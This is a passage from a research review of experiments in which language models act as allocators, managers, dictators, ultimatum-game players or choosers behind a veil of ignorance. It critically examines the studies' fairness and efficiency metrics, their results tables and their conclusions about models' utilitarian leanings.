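An option's label can also affect how often models choose it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models could choose between two patients who differed only in past behaviour that had harmed their health, or take a third option, normally labelled "decide randomly". The researchers tested three labels that promised equal chances and one that presented the option as abstaining. Models took the third option very often under all three equal-chance labels, and less often, though still in most trials, when it meant abstaining. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took it every time under every label, while Llama 3.3 70B was the most sensitive to the wording. Some sensitivity is reasonable, because a lottery gives each patient an equal chance of treatment, while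 abstaining may leave the choice to somebody else.

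## Models handing out work over many rounds

In the experiments so far, a planner divided everything at once and never learned the results. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models from 2025 act as managers, who handed out work repeatedly and learned along the way who did it well. They concluded that most of the models are utilitarian by default, favouring the largest total at the expense of equality. The models did hand out the work unequally, but the inequality raised output surprisingly little.

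### A mayor with twelve workers

The prompt casts the model as the mayor of a small town with many tasks and 12 "members" to do them. The tasks are mathematics problems and research questions that require putting several facts together. The members are smaller language models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, under names such as LLL and DDD. The prompt tells the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and each round then runs as follows:

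1. The mayor receives a task and names one member to do it.
2. That member tries the task and earns a commission, whether or not the answer is right. Members who are not chosen earn nothing.
3. If the answer is wrong, the mayor can give the same task to somebody else.
4. The mayor sees every member's record so far, the town's overall return and the current Gini coefficient.

The return is the total reward divided by the total approximate computing time in seconds. A right answer counts as 100 in the feedback, and the time is the length of the member's answer divided by the speed at which that member produces text. A return of 50 means one right answer for every two seconds.

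The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor has spread the assignments:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2n² × mean of x)

where xᵢ is the amount of work member i has received and n is 12. If k of the 12 members share the work equally and the rest get none, 1 − Gini is k/12. Shi and colleagues use 1 − Gini as their measure of fairness and multiply it by efficiency:

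score = (1 − Gini) × return

The work first appeared in October 2025, and the detailed figures below are from that draft. The second-to-last column shows the rank correlation between the number of tasks each member received and the ability scores the mayor saw at the start. The last column shows the rank correlation between the number of tasks and the return the member actually produced.

| Model | Score | 1 − Gini | Return | Link to initial labels | Link to results |
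|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.04 | 0.531 | 59.38 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 28.06 | 0.446 | 69.46 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.59 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 26.83 | 0.491 | 58.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
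| o4-mini | 26.52 | 0.445 | 61.35 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.84 | 0.475 | 54.51 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-chat | 24.82 | 0.476 | 56.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.72 | 0.547 | 46.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Max-preview | 24.61 | 0.572 | 49.18 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24.20 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.17 | 0.478 | 54.20 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.68 | 0.523 | 46.42 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
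| Grok 4 | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.20 | 0.438 | 61.27 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| o3 | 21.69 | 0.433 | 52.07 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-High | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Only Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored above 0.6 on fairness; Shi and colleagues describe scores below that as high inequality. GPT-5-High (GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting) distributed work about as unequally as a mayor who divides it among five members and gives the other seven none. Models that users rate highly in general conversation often ranked low here.

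The scores are not exactly the product of the two averages, perhaps because Shi and colleagues averaged over rounds or runs. Multiplying the averages would put Claude Sonnet 4 first instead of fifth, so the order at the top depends on how the scores are calculated.

### How much output the inequality bought

A utilitarian mayor accepts inequality in exchange for output, so the models' output matters. GPT-5-High reached a return of 44.26, compared with 33.80 for random assignment and 122.19 for a simple rule based only on efficiency. That is only 12% of the way from random assignment to the efficiency rule. The average for all 20 models was 23%, and Hunyuan-TurboS, the most productive, reached 40%.

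GPT-5-High also had the most unequal allocation. Eighteen of the other 19 models distributed work more equally and achieved higher output, so its inequality looks more like a mistake about whom to choose than a utilitarian preference for total output.

The low returns are partly excusable, since a mayor loses some output while trying out members to learn what they can do. The models were also told to be both fair and efficient, so a model might accept lower output to be fair. But then its division should at least be fairly equal, and most of these models did not achieve that. The same instruction makes "by default" a doubtful description of the models' behavior, because they had already been asked to balance the two aims.

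Random assignment outscored 15 of the 20 models, partly because equality can make up for a low return in the score. If all members did the same number of tasks, the Gini coefficient would be zero and the score would equal the return. A mayor who assigned tasks to members in turn should get about the same return as random assignment, for a score near 34, well above the top model's 30.13 (DeepSeek-V3). But a mayor with the efficiency rule's return of 122.19 could match DeepSeek-V3 even with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. A model could therefore have won with a far more unequal allocation if it had favoured the members who produced the highest returns.

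### Ability labels and observed results

Shi and colleagues think that some models favoured the wrong members because they kept relying on members' initial descriptions after seeing how the members performed. The mayor starts with a table of each member's results on five standard tests, with averages from 14.14 for DDD to 46.6 for LLL. These scores are a poor guide to the return because they measure ability and leave out cost. According to the prompt, the description includes cost, but the table has no cost column.

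Labels and results can differ widely. In one example of the feedback, a mayor guided by labels would keep giving tasks to OOO, which has a label of 43.59 but has failed all three of its tasks at a cost of 5.6. EEE has a label of only 27.16 but has solved one of its two tasks at a cost of 0.76, for a return of 132.

The correlations partly support this explanation. The average correlation between labels and task counts is 0.61 among the five highest-ranked models and 0.81 among the five lowest. Grok 4 fits the explanation best, since its assignments followed the labels closely (0.88) and the results hardly at all (0.26). But the correlation with results is nearly the same for the top five (0.69) and the bottom five (0.63). Most of the weak models did respond to results, but apparently also gave the labels too much weight. Even that doesn't explain why o3 came 18th, since its correlations were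 much like those of GPT-4.1, which came sixth.

A rank correlation also measures only whether the best members got the most tasks, not how many more they got. A member who never gets a task can't build up a good record, so a mayor's early choices help to produce the results that later seem to justify them.

### Early luck

That last problem also arises in the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard task in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new ones against repeating what has worked. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models often settle too quickly on an option that has paid off. The same tendency could explain why the mayors' assignments were concentrated and only moderately productive.

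Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this in a setting where concentrating work could not improve results. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling jobs over 40 rounds. Each job has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model learns after each choice whether the hire succeeded, and its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, so any pattern of hiring yields 36 successes on average.

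The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. To measure how far a model sorts groups into types, Wu and colleagues use a *stratification index*:

SI = 2 − (average over groups of H), where H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

and pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that fall in job type j. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types, 1 if each group is split evenly between two types, and 2 if each group does only one type of work.

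| | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human subjects | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

People also sorted the groups into different jobs, but the models did it to a much greater degree. Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. No principle about total output can explain the sorting, because it raised nobody's output. Which group ended up in which jobs mostly varied from run to run, as one would expect if early successes had set the pattern. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, its runs resembled one another more, so the invented names or their order in the prompt may have played some part.

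The sorting persisted when Wu and colleagues replaced the jobs with places for refugees or postings for conscripts and removed the points for success. Written reasoning reduced it only slightly, and raising the temperature had little effect. Adding diversity to the stated objective reduced it most reliably.

The members in Shi and colleagues' study differ in ability, so some concentration of work is efficient, and a mayor can't spread the work more widely without a loss. A planner could instead use a statistical method that keeps testing the recipients. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* develops such methods, in which the planner states the welfare function openly, assigns resources partly at random and estimates the recipients' utilities from the results.

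### Does a count of tasks measure welfare?

Calling a high return utilitarian assumes that townspeople benefit from the solved tasks, and the prompt does not mention any such benefit. The return measures what the town gets out of its members, but a utilitarian cares about what people get, and in this benchmark the members get commissions. Every assignment comes with a commission, successful or not, so moving a task from one member to another leaves the number of commissions unchanged. A mayor who counted each commission as one unit of utility would have no utilitarian reason to prefer capable members. She would even have a slight reason to prefer incapable ones, because a failed task can go to a second member, who earns a commission too. If money is worth more to people who have less of it, as it usually is, a utilitarian would spread the commissions out.

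The Gini coefficient is closer to the members' interests, but it treats all tasks as alike. Some tasks take longer than others, and a person with enough to do may not want another one. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) discusses caseworkers whose preferences depend on a child's age, language and location. Taking turns gives them similar numbers of cases but doesn't account for these preferences. The paper proposes that workers state their preferences at the start and use budgets of artificial money to buy chances of getting particular kinds of future task. The market cuts the budget of anyone who would otherwise get too many tasks.

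A final count also leaves out timing. If one member does six tasks in the first half and another does six in the second, their totals are equal, but the second member went without income for the first half. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) makes this criticism of fairness measures in general. It also cites a proof that limiting envy to a single item after every round can be incompatible with Pareto efficiency, so a planner who tries to be fair throughout may have to accept some inefficiency.

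### Language models in place of workers

The members are programs that do not get tired, need their commissions or resent being passed over. The model acting as mayor may well identify them as programs, because although the prompt speaks of a town and its members, the labels are scores on IFEval, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, which are tests for language models. A note also describes IFEval as measuring "the model's ability to follow explicit formatting instructions". A mayor that identified the tests would have good reason to send each question to the program best suited to it, since nobody's welfare would be at stake. Inequality among programs is harmless, so the results are little evidence of how the same model would treat human workers. Researchers could test this by describing the members as people with families and seeing whether the mayor spread the work more evenly.

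Results that seem to come from the allocator can also depend on the recipients. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put model managers in charge of four model workers who could contribute tokens to a common effort. Qwen workers cooperated 91–95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, while Claude and Grok workers always cooperated, even under a Qwen manager. The manager still affected how much workers contributed. Claude workers gave 10.0 tokens under Qwen and nearly 20 under Claude or Grok. Shi and colleagues gave every mayor the same kind of pool of recipients, so it is still reasonable to compare mayors. However, the size of the trade-off between equality and return is specific to these 12 members and their speeds.

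### Three rounds of memory

The mayor sees only the last three rounds of the exchange in full, and it sees older events only through the running table of records. With that table it can still follow some simple rules, such as choosing the member with the highest return or the fewest tasks. But it loses the reasons for older assignments, and it can't tell whether a member's earlier failure was only due to an unusually hard question. The ability labels stay in the prompt throughout, which may be one reason some models relied on them so much. Running the same models with the full history would show how much of the inequality comes from the short memory.

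With so little memory, the mayor depends heavily on the table, and the example table that Shi and colleagues print has inconsistent figures. A total reward of 100 and a total cost of 17.05 make a return of 5.9, but the stated return is 11.73. The task counts give a Gini coefficient of 0.22 by their own formula, not the stated 0.16. This may just be a slip in preparing the example, but if the mayors received figures like these, they were misinformed about both of the things they had to balance.

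### Shorter answers

Shi and colleagues also limited how much the mayor could write before choosing. They report that DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could give only one short sentence of explanation (their detailed results put it at 0.42), and that returns improved. They conclude that models become more utilitarian when they think less. The detailed results for nine models support only half of this:

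| | Answer length, normal → shortest | 1 − Gini | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 358 → 45 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 53.7 → 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 134 → 39 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 59.4 → 59.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 147 → 27 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 47.6 → 58.7 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 430 → 36 | 0.45 → 0.26 | 69.5 → 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 106 → 34 | 0.48 → 0.43 | 61.6 → 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,058 → 762 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 61.3 → 53.7 |
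| o3 | 364 → 365 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 52.1 → 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,600 → 1,028 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 46.8 → 62.6 |
| GPT-5-High | 768 → 499 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 44.3 → 49.7 |

(DeepSeek-V3.1's normal fairness is 0.47 here and 0.53 on the leaderboard. The two add up to 1, so one of them is probably a Gini coefficient in the wrong column.)

Eight of the nine models divided work less equally, but the return rose clearly for only three, fell clearly for three others, and fell slightly on average. Hunyuan-TurboS became much more unequal and lost a third of its return, which a utilitarian would not want. A likelier explanation than utilitarianism is that a mayor who writes less considers fewer members and goes back to a familiar one. This saves effort, and the return can still rise if the familiar member happens to be good.

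o3 is a useful warning about noise. It wrote as much as before, yet its return dropped by a fifth. Either the instruction changed its choices without shortening its answers, or returns vary a good deal between runs for no particular reason. In the second case, many of the smaller differences in the table mean nothing. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions answer length.

### Promised rewards, threats and appeals to norms

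In another test, Shi and colleagues added a short text in favour of fairness to the mayor's instructions. One version promised that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position, and another threatened dismissal. Two more appealed to norms, either to the shared values of the group ("identification") or to fairness as a principle right in itself ("internalization"). They used the five highest- and five lowest-ranked models, with these average effects:

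| Added text | Change in 1 − Gini | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Promised reward | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Threat | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Identification | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| Internalization | +0.02 | −1.03 |

Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral argument. But the reward and threat prompts both begin with "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while neither appeal to norms contains a command. The command alone could explain the difference. Testing that sentence without the reward or threat would show whether it does. The labels of the two appeals also seem to be swapped in the printed prompts, where the "identification" text is about justice and the "internalization" text promises acceptance by the members. Both appeals have small effects, so a swap would matter little.

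Some models gave up a lot of output to divide work more fairly. Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70, but its return fell from 71.8 to 53.2. Other models became fairer without losing output. With a promised reward, DeepSeek-V3's fairness rose from 0.59 to 0.64 and its return rose from 53.7 to 57.0, so its original division was less equal than it needed to be.

The draft also describes the models' utilitarian leaning as resilient because most stayed below 0.6 on fairness even under the strongest persuasion. However, six of the 11 models in the detailed results exceeded 0.6 under the promised reward. Adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's fairness by more than the difference between first and last place on the leaderboard, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4. The scores without such additions are better read as responses to one set of instructions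 than as evidence of a settled principle.

### When several models share the decision

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) had two agents negotiate an allocation and told one of them to follow a particular ethical framework. On the measure meant to match utilitarianism, that agent scored 5.170 when told to be utilitarian and 5.541 when told to give priority to the worse off. The paper attributes the difference to a leaning towards the worse off in the other agent, which was not told to follow any framework.

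Other studies use a *commons game*, in which players draw on a shared stock that can run out, so the timing of each share affects how much is left to divide later. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested six models and found that when one player had power over the rest, results worsened by 29% to 86.7%, depending on the measure and the game. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups in which every candidate for leader was cooperative preserved the stock in every run, scored 0.94 on equality and earned a total payoff of 173. Groups with mostly competitive candidates earned more, 218, but preserved the stock in only 60% of runs and scored 0.72 on equality. When all the candidates were competitive, the stock ran out after one cycle and the groups earned only 100. Their equality score of 0.79 was still higher than the 0.59 of groups with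 a balanced mix of candidates, which earned 194.

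## Models choosing with a stake in the outcome, or behind a veil of ignorance

The mayors and planners in the previous sections gained nothing from their decisions. People who divide money or goods often want some for themselves, and economists use two games to measure how much they will give up. Researchers run both games on language models, along with experiments in which the chooser will get a share but doesn't know which one.

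### The dictator and ultimatum games

In the *dictator game*, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would give nothing. People give about 28% on average, according to the review of human experiments that *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses as a benchmark.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player, the proposer, offers part of a sum to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites reviews in which human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often offer half.

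In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer who thinks that responders will refuse anything below 40% will offer 40%, just as a generous one might. A dictator has no such strategic reason to give, because the recipient can't retaliate. The difference between a player's ultimatum offer and dictator gift is therefore a rough measure of the player's caution about rejection.

Refusing a low offer in a one-off game serves no strategic purpose, but it is poor evidence that someone would divide the money fairly if they were in charge. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. Fehr and Schmidt's formula attributes this to a dislike of being behind. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, call the same motive spite, because the responder puts a negative weight on the other player's money. Their estimates from human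 data predict that two types of people reject low offers, one that gives nothing as a dictator and one that gives a substantial share.

### Models as dictators

An early study, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), gave models the dictator games of Charness and Rabin. The first draft used GPT-3. Models chose equal payoffs when the prompt said they cared only about equity, and the largest total payoff when it said they cared about efficiency. In the 2026 revision, which uses newer models, some choose the largest total without any such instruction and others tend to be selfish.

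Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each version up to ten times, varying the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question). Most models usually gave half, and otherwise tended to give more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen was more likely than the others to keep the larger share.

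Giving half is weak evidence of which principle a model applies, because maximin, Nash welfare and equality all select the equal split. A planner who counts dollars as utility has no reason to prefer any split, since each dollar that one player loses goes to the other and the total never changes. Giving away more than half violates those three principles, so the most generous models were not following a principle of fair division unless they assumed that the stranger needed the money more.

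Some models' choices also changed with the wording of the prompt. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. Replacing a short system prompt with the long one from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to half in every version.

### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig had six models play both roles of the ultimatum game with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI model. They asked each question 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and the model had to give a short rationale before its number. Responders stated the lowest share they would accept rather than responding to actual offers.

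| | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Change in offer when the stake rises tenfold (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | −5.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | +5.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | −5.5 |

GPT-5 mini was close to the selfish prediction in both roles. Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered more than half on average, which people seldom do. Llama 3.3 seems to match the human average of just over 40% only because its answers varied so much. It offered about 92% of $10 when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person, according to a regression that averages over the two kinds of opponent.

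As responders, most models would accept much less than people usually do. Araujo and Uhlig take 25% as a reasonable estimate of the lowest share a person would accept, and four of the six models had a lower average minimum. Mistral's minimum was close to half. Llama 3.2 accepted only half or more, except when it played for itself against another AI, when it accepted small amounts.

The rationales were mostly about avoiding rejection, and fairness often appeared in them only as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give the AI responder $9 to make acceptance more likely. This is bad advice even for a cautious proposer. An equal split leaves the proposer $5, so offering $9 earns more on average only if responders reject equal splits more than 80% of the time.

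### Does a larger stake change the share?

Whatever the size of the stake, a purely selfish proposer who expected a purely selfish responder would offer a tiny share, and a proposer who believed in equal shares would offer half. In the table, though, larger stakes made four models less generous and Gemma more generous, and only GPT-5 mini kept offering the same share.

These averages combine situations in which the stake had very different effects. The next table shows approximate offers for two models, calculated from the Araujo and Uhlig regression that lets the effect of the stake vary by pairing.

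| Proposer and responder | DeepSeek, $10 | DeepSeek, $10,000 | Gemma 3, $10 | Gemma 3, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and AI | 54% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| AI and person | 50% | 50% | 11% | 29% |
| Person, advised by the model, and AI | 10% | 10% | 0% | 86% |
| Person, advised by the model, and person | 49% | 46% | 0% | 7% |

When both players were AIs, DeepSeek's offers depended almost entirely on the stake. Gemma advised a person to offer an AI next to nothing out of $10 but most of $10,000, which makes no sense as either generosity or strategy. The models' answers within each situation were mostly very uniform, so these differences were not random noise. No single attitude to money explains the answers across situations.

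Einwiller and colleagues also found that models responded differently to larger sums in the dictator game. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

### Money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig also checked whether the offers would have maximized the proposer's earnings. They assumed that a human responder refuses anything under 25% and that an AI responder refuses anything under the model's own average minimum for that situation. A proposer facing a person could then keep up to 75%, but would get nothing after offering less than 25%.

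By this measure, every model gave up a large share of the possible earnings in at least some situations. GPT-5 mini, the most selfish proposer, lost about 92% when advising a person who faced another person, because nearly all its offers were below the threshold. This figure assumes that everyone refuses an offer of 24% and accepts one of 25%. Some people would accept a low offer, so the real loss would be smaller.

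DeepSeek advised users to offer an AI 10%, but when it was the AI responding to a human proposer, its minimum was about 27% of $10, so it would have refused the offer it recommended. The resulting loss doesn't depend on any guess about how people would respond. The two answers fail a moral test described by Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, in which a person asks what would happen if the other player used the same strategy. Someone who demands more than they offer would always end up with nothing.

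### Estimating inequality aversion from bargaining

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* tried to summarise both roles with Fehr and Schmidt's α (dislike of being behind) and β (dislike of being ahead). Gemma-7B, a much smaller and older model than Gemma 3 27B, divided pools of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each pool size. The estimates were α = 0.454 and β = 0.542, compared with typical human values of 0.6–1.0 and 0.2–0.3. They suggest a stronger dislike of being ahead than of being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

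The estimate of α is doubtful. The study calculated it from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and reports that Gemma accepted essentially any positive offer. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 ends up 8 units behind, so the formula gives a utility of 1 − 8α, and the responder should accept only if α is at most 0.125. With α = 0.454, the responder would refuse. Small pools are compatible with higher values of α because offers are whole numbers. The smallest positive offer from a pool of 3 is a third of the money, and a responder with any α up to 1 could accept it. In every case, acceptance sets only an upper limit on α, so the true value could be zero.

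The researchers derive β from offers, which they report at 46–48% in a version of the game that gave both players a gender. In the formula, a proposer with β above 0.5 prefers an equal split even if the responder would accept less, so a β of 0.542 fits these offers. But a proposer with a β of zero might offer the same amount to avoid rejection. To rule that out, the researchers would need to run a dictator game with the same pools.

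### Newer models and the last round

More recent models differ at least as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the sum, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between two OpenAI models. GPT-4o cooperated too much to maximise its payoff, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, came closer to the maximum.

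Affonso's repeated games also help separate generosity from strategy. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over ten rounds, even a selfish player may cooperate to keep the other player cooperating. This reason is absent in the last round, as it is in the dictator game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices up to round nine and never in round ten, which suggests that its earlier cooperation was strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso points out that Claude may simply not have reasoned about the end of the game.

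Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma also did not demand less when they negotiated over shares. Cooperation rates changed from one version to the next. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 nano 1.5%, while Google's models became more cooperative over the same period. Model size explains part of OpenAI's decline, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

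### What is a stake to a model that earns nothing?

The prompt in these experiments described some of the money as belonging to the models, but they received none. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that an ordinary chatbot owns no property, supports no family and loses nothing when one policy is chosen over another. The students in Bonn also divided imaginary goods, but they knew from experience what it is like to get less than somebody else.

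Araujo and Uhlig's comparison of advising and playing is the best evidence on whether the models' choices depend on who owns the money. If a model wanted money for itself, it should bargain at least as hard on its own behalf as for a user. But DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and both Llama models bargained harder for the user, offering 5 to 72 percentage points less than when the money was their own. The difference was not significant for Gemma and Mistral. Training to be helpful could explain the harder bargaining, since it gives a model a reason to protect the user's money but not its own. Such a model isn't necessarily making a sacrifice when it gives away most of "its" $10.

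A single word in the prompt can also make a model look self-interested. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play the dictator game. It gave 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous, and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish, which is still nearly as much as the average person gives.

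Zhang and colleagues then found the internal signals that differed between the generous and selfish versions and changed them directly while keeping the prompt neutral. Pushing the signals in the generous direction moved gifts towards half, and the opposite push moved them towards zero. The intervention also affected other games. In the ultimatum game, it raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. A purely generous responder would accept less, so the signals seem to relate more to equal splits than to kindness to the other player. The model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the intervention was not just altering numbers in general.

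### When the planner is one of the recipients

Hosseini and Khanna made the planner one of the people receiving goods. Two of the Bonn problems allow a comparison of human subjects' choices with and without a stake in the outcome. Case 9 has the same structure as case 6, but with slightly different numbers, a different order and the student in the place of person 2.

In case 9, 34.1% of students chose the envy-free, efficient allocation, which gave them 60 and the others 54 and 49, while 30% chose 43 for everyone. In case 6, 28.1% chose the allocation matching the first and 32.6% chose the one matching the second. The more profitable allocation was slightly more popular in case 9, but the answers to the two cases did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

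Hosseini and Khanna gave the models these two problems and added versions in which the model was person 3 or, in case 2, either person 2 or person 3. The table shows what that person received under each model's most common answer, first when the model was an outside planner and then when it was that person.

| Model's place | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
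| Case 2, person 2 | 48 → 48 | 48 → 48 | 93 → 48 | 93 → 93 |
| Case 2, person 3 | 43 → 52 | 43 → 23 | 20 → 25 | 20 → 20 |
| Case 6, person 2 | 60 → 20 | 60 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| Case 6, person 3 | 52 → 54 | 52 → 54 | 52 → 97 | 97 → 97 |

(The rises from 52 to 54 come from the slightly different numbers in the new version, as the person gets the same good.)

No model was consistently selfish or self-sacrificing. Gemini gave up 45 units in one instance and gained 45 in another. GPT-4o gained 9 as person 3 in case 2, but its new answer, (47, 45, 52), also raised the lowest utility from 43 to 45. A planner with no stake in the outcome would have made the same change if it followed maximin, which maximizes the lowest utility. As person 2 in case 6, GPT-4o most often chose the allocation with the largest total, which gave 20 to itself and 97 to person 3.

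Claude's losses came from discarding a good that was worth 20 to itself and no more than 4 to anyone else. An impartial planner has no reason to do this, since the waste hardly benefits anybody. When Claude was an outside planner, it also tended to give each person one favourite good and discard the rest, so modesty may not explain the waste.

Another weakness of the comparison based on case 6 is that the new version of the case changes the order of the people and goods as well as the planner's place. Earlier tests showed that reordering alone often changes these models' answers. A better test would change only the sentence that tells the model who it is.

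### Why the veil leads to two different principles

A chooser behind a veil of ignorance has a stake in the outcome but doesn't know what it is. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this idea but reached different conclusions because they disagreed about what the chooser should assume.

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and so picks the society with the highest average utility. Rawls's chooser doesn't know the probabilities, has no grounds for assuming that all positions are equally likely, and can't repeat the choice if it turns out badly. Rawls argued that it makes sense to look at the worst position first if the worst-off would have tolerable lives under his principles but might have intolerable ones under the alternatives.

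A chooser's attitude to risk can put her between these views. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) considers a person assigned a place at random, and shows that the best design for her moves from utilitarian towards maximin as she becomes more risk-averse. Risk aversion matters in experiments that use incomes instead of utilities, because an extra $1,000 is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Even Harsanyi's chooser would therefore accept a lower average income in exchange for a higher minimum.

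### Groups of people and groups of models

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned the veil into a laboratory experiment. Participants had to agree as a group on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own income class. The principle then determined what they earned, so they had a real stake. Most groups wanted the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum:

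maximise the average income, subject to (lowest income) ≥ F

where F is the floor. This rule gives absolute priority to the worst-off below the floor and none above it. It therefore agrees with neither Rawls nor Harsanyi, although a cautious follower of Harsanyi might find it a convenient approximation.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents that discussed the principles with one another. The agents favoured the same principle as people did, but agreed much more uniformly. The underlying model and the language in which the researchers described the agents' personas both significantly influenced the results.

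This is the closest match between people and models in any of these experiments, but they may have made similar choices for different reasons. The human groups had money at risk, while the agents didn't. The original experiment is also famous enough to be in the agents' training data, and if they were partly repeating its result, they should agree with each other more than people do. Changing a persona's language should not affect a chooser who doesn't know their place in society, unless views about fairness differ between languages.

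### Four imaginary societies

*Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop paper by Dong, Ma and colleagues, reports how four open models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen 3) chose among four societies. Each society had a high-income and a low-income group, and the prompt said that chance would decide which group the model would join.

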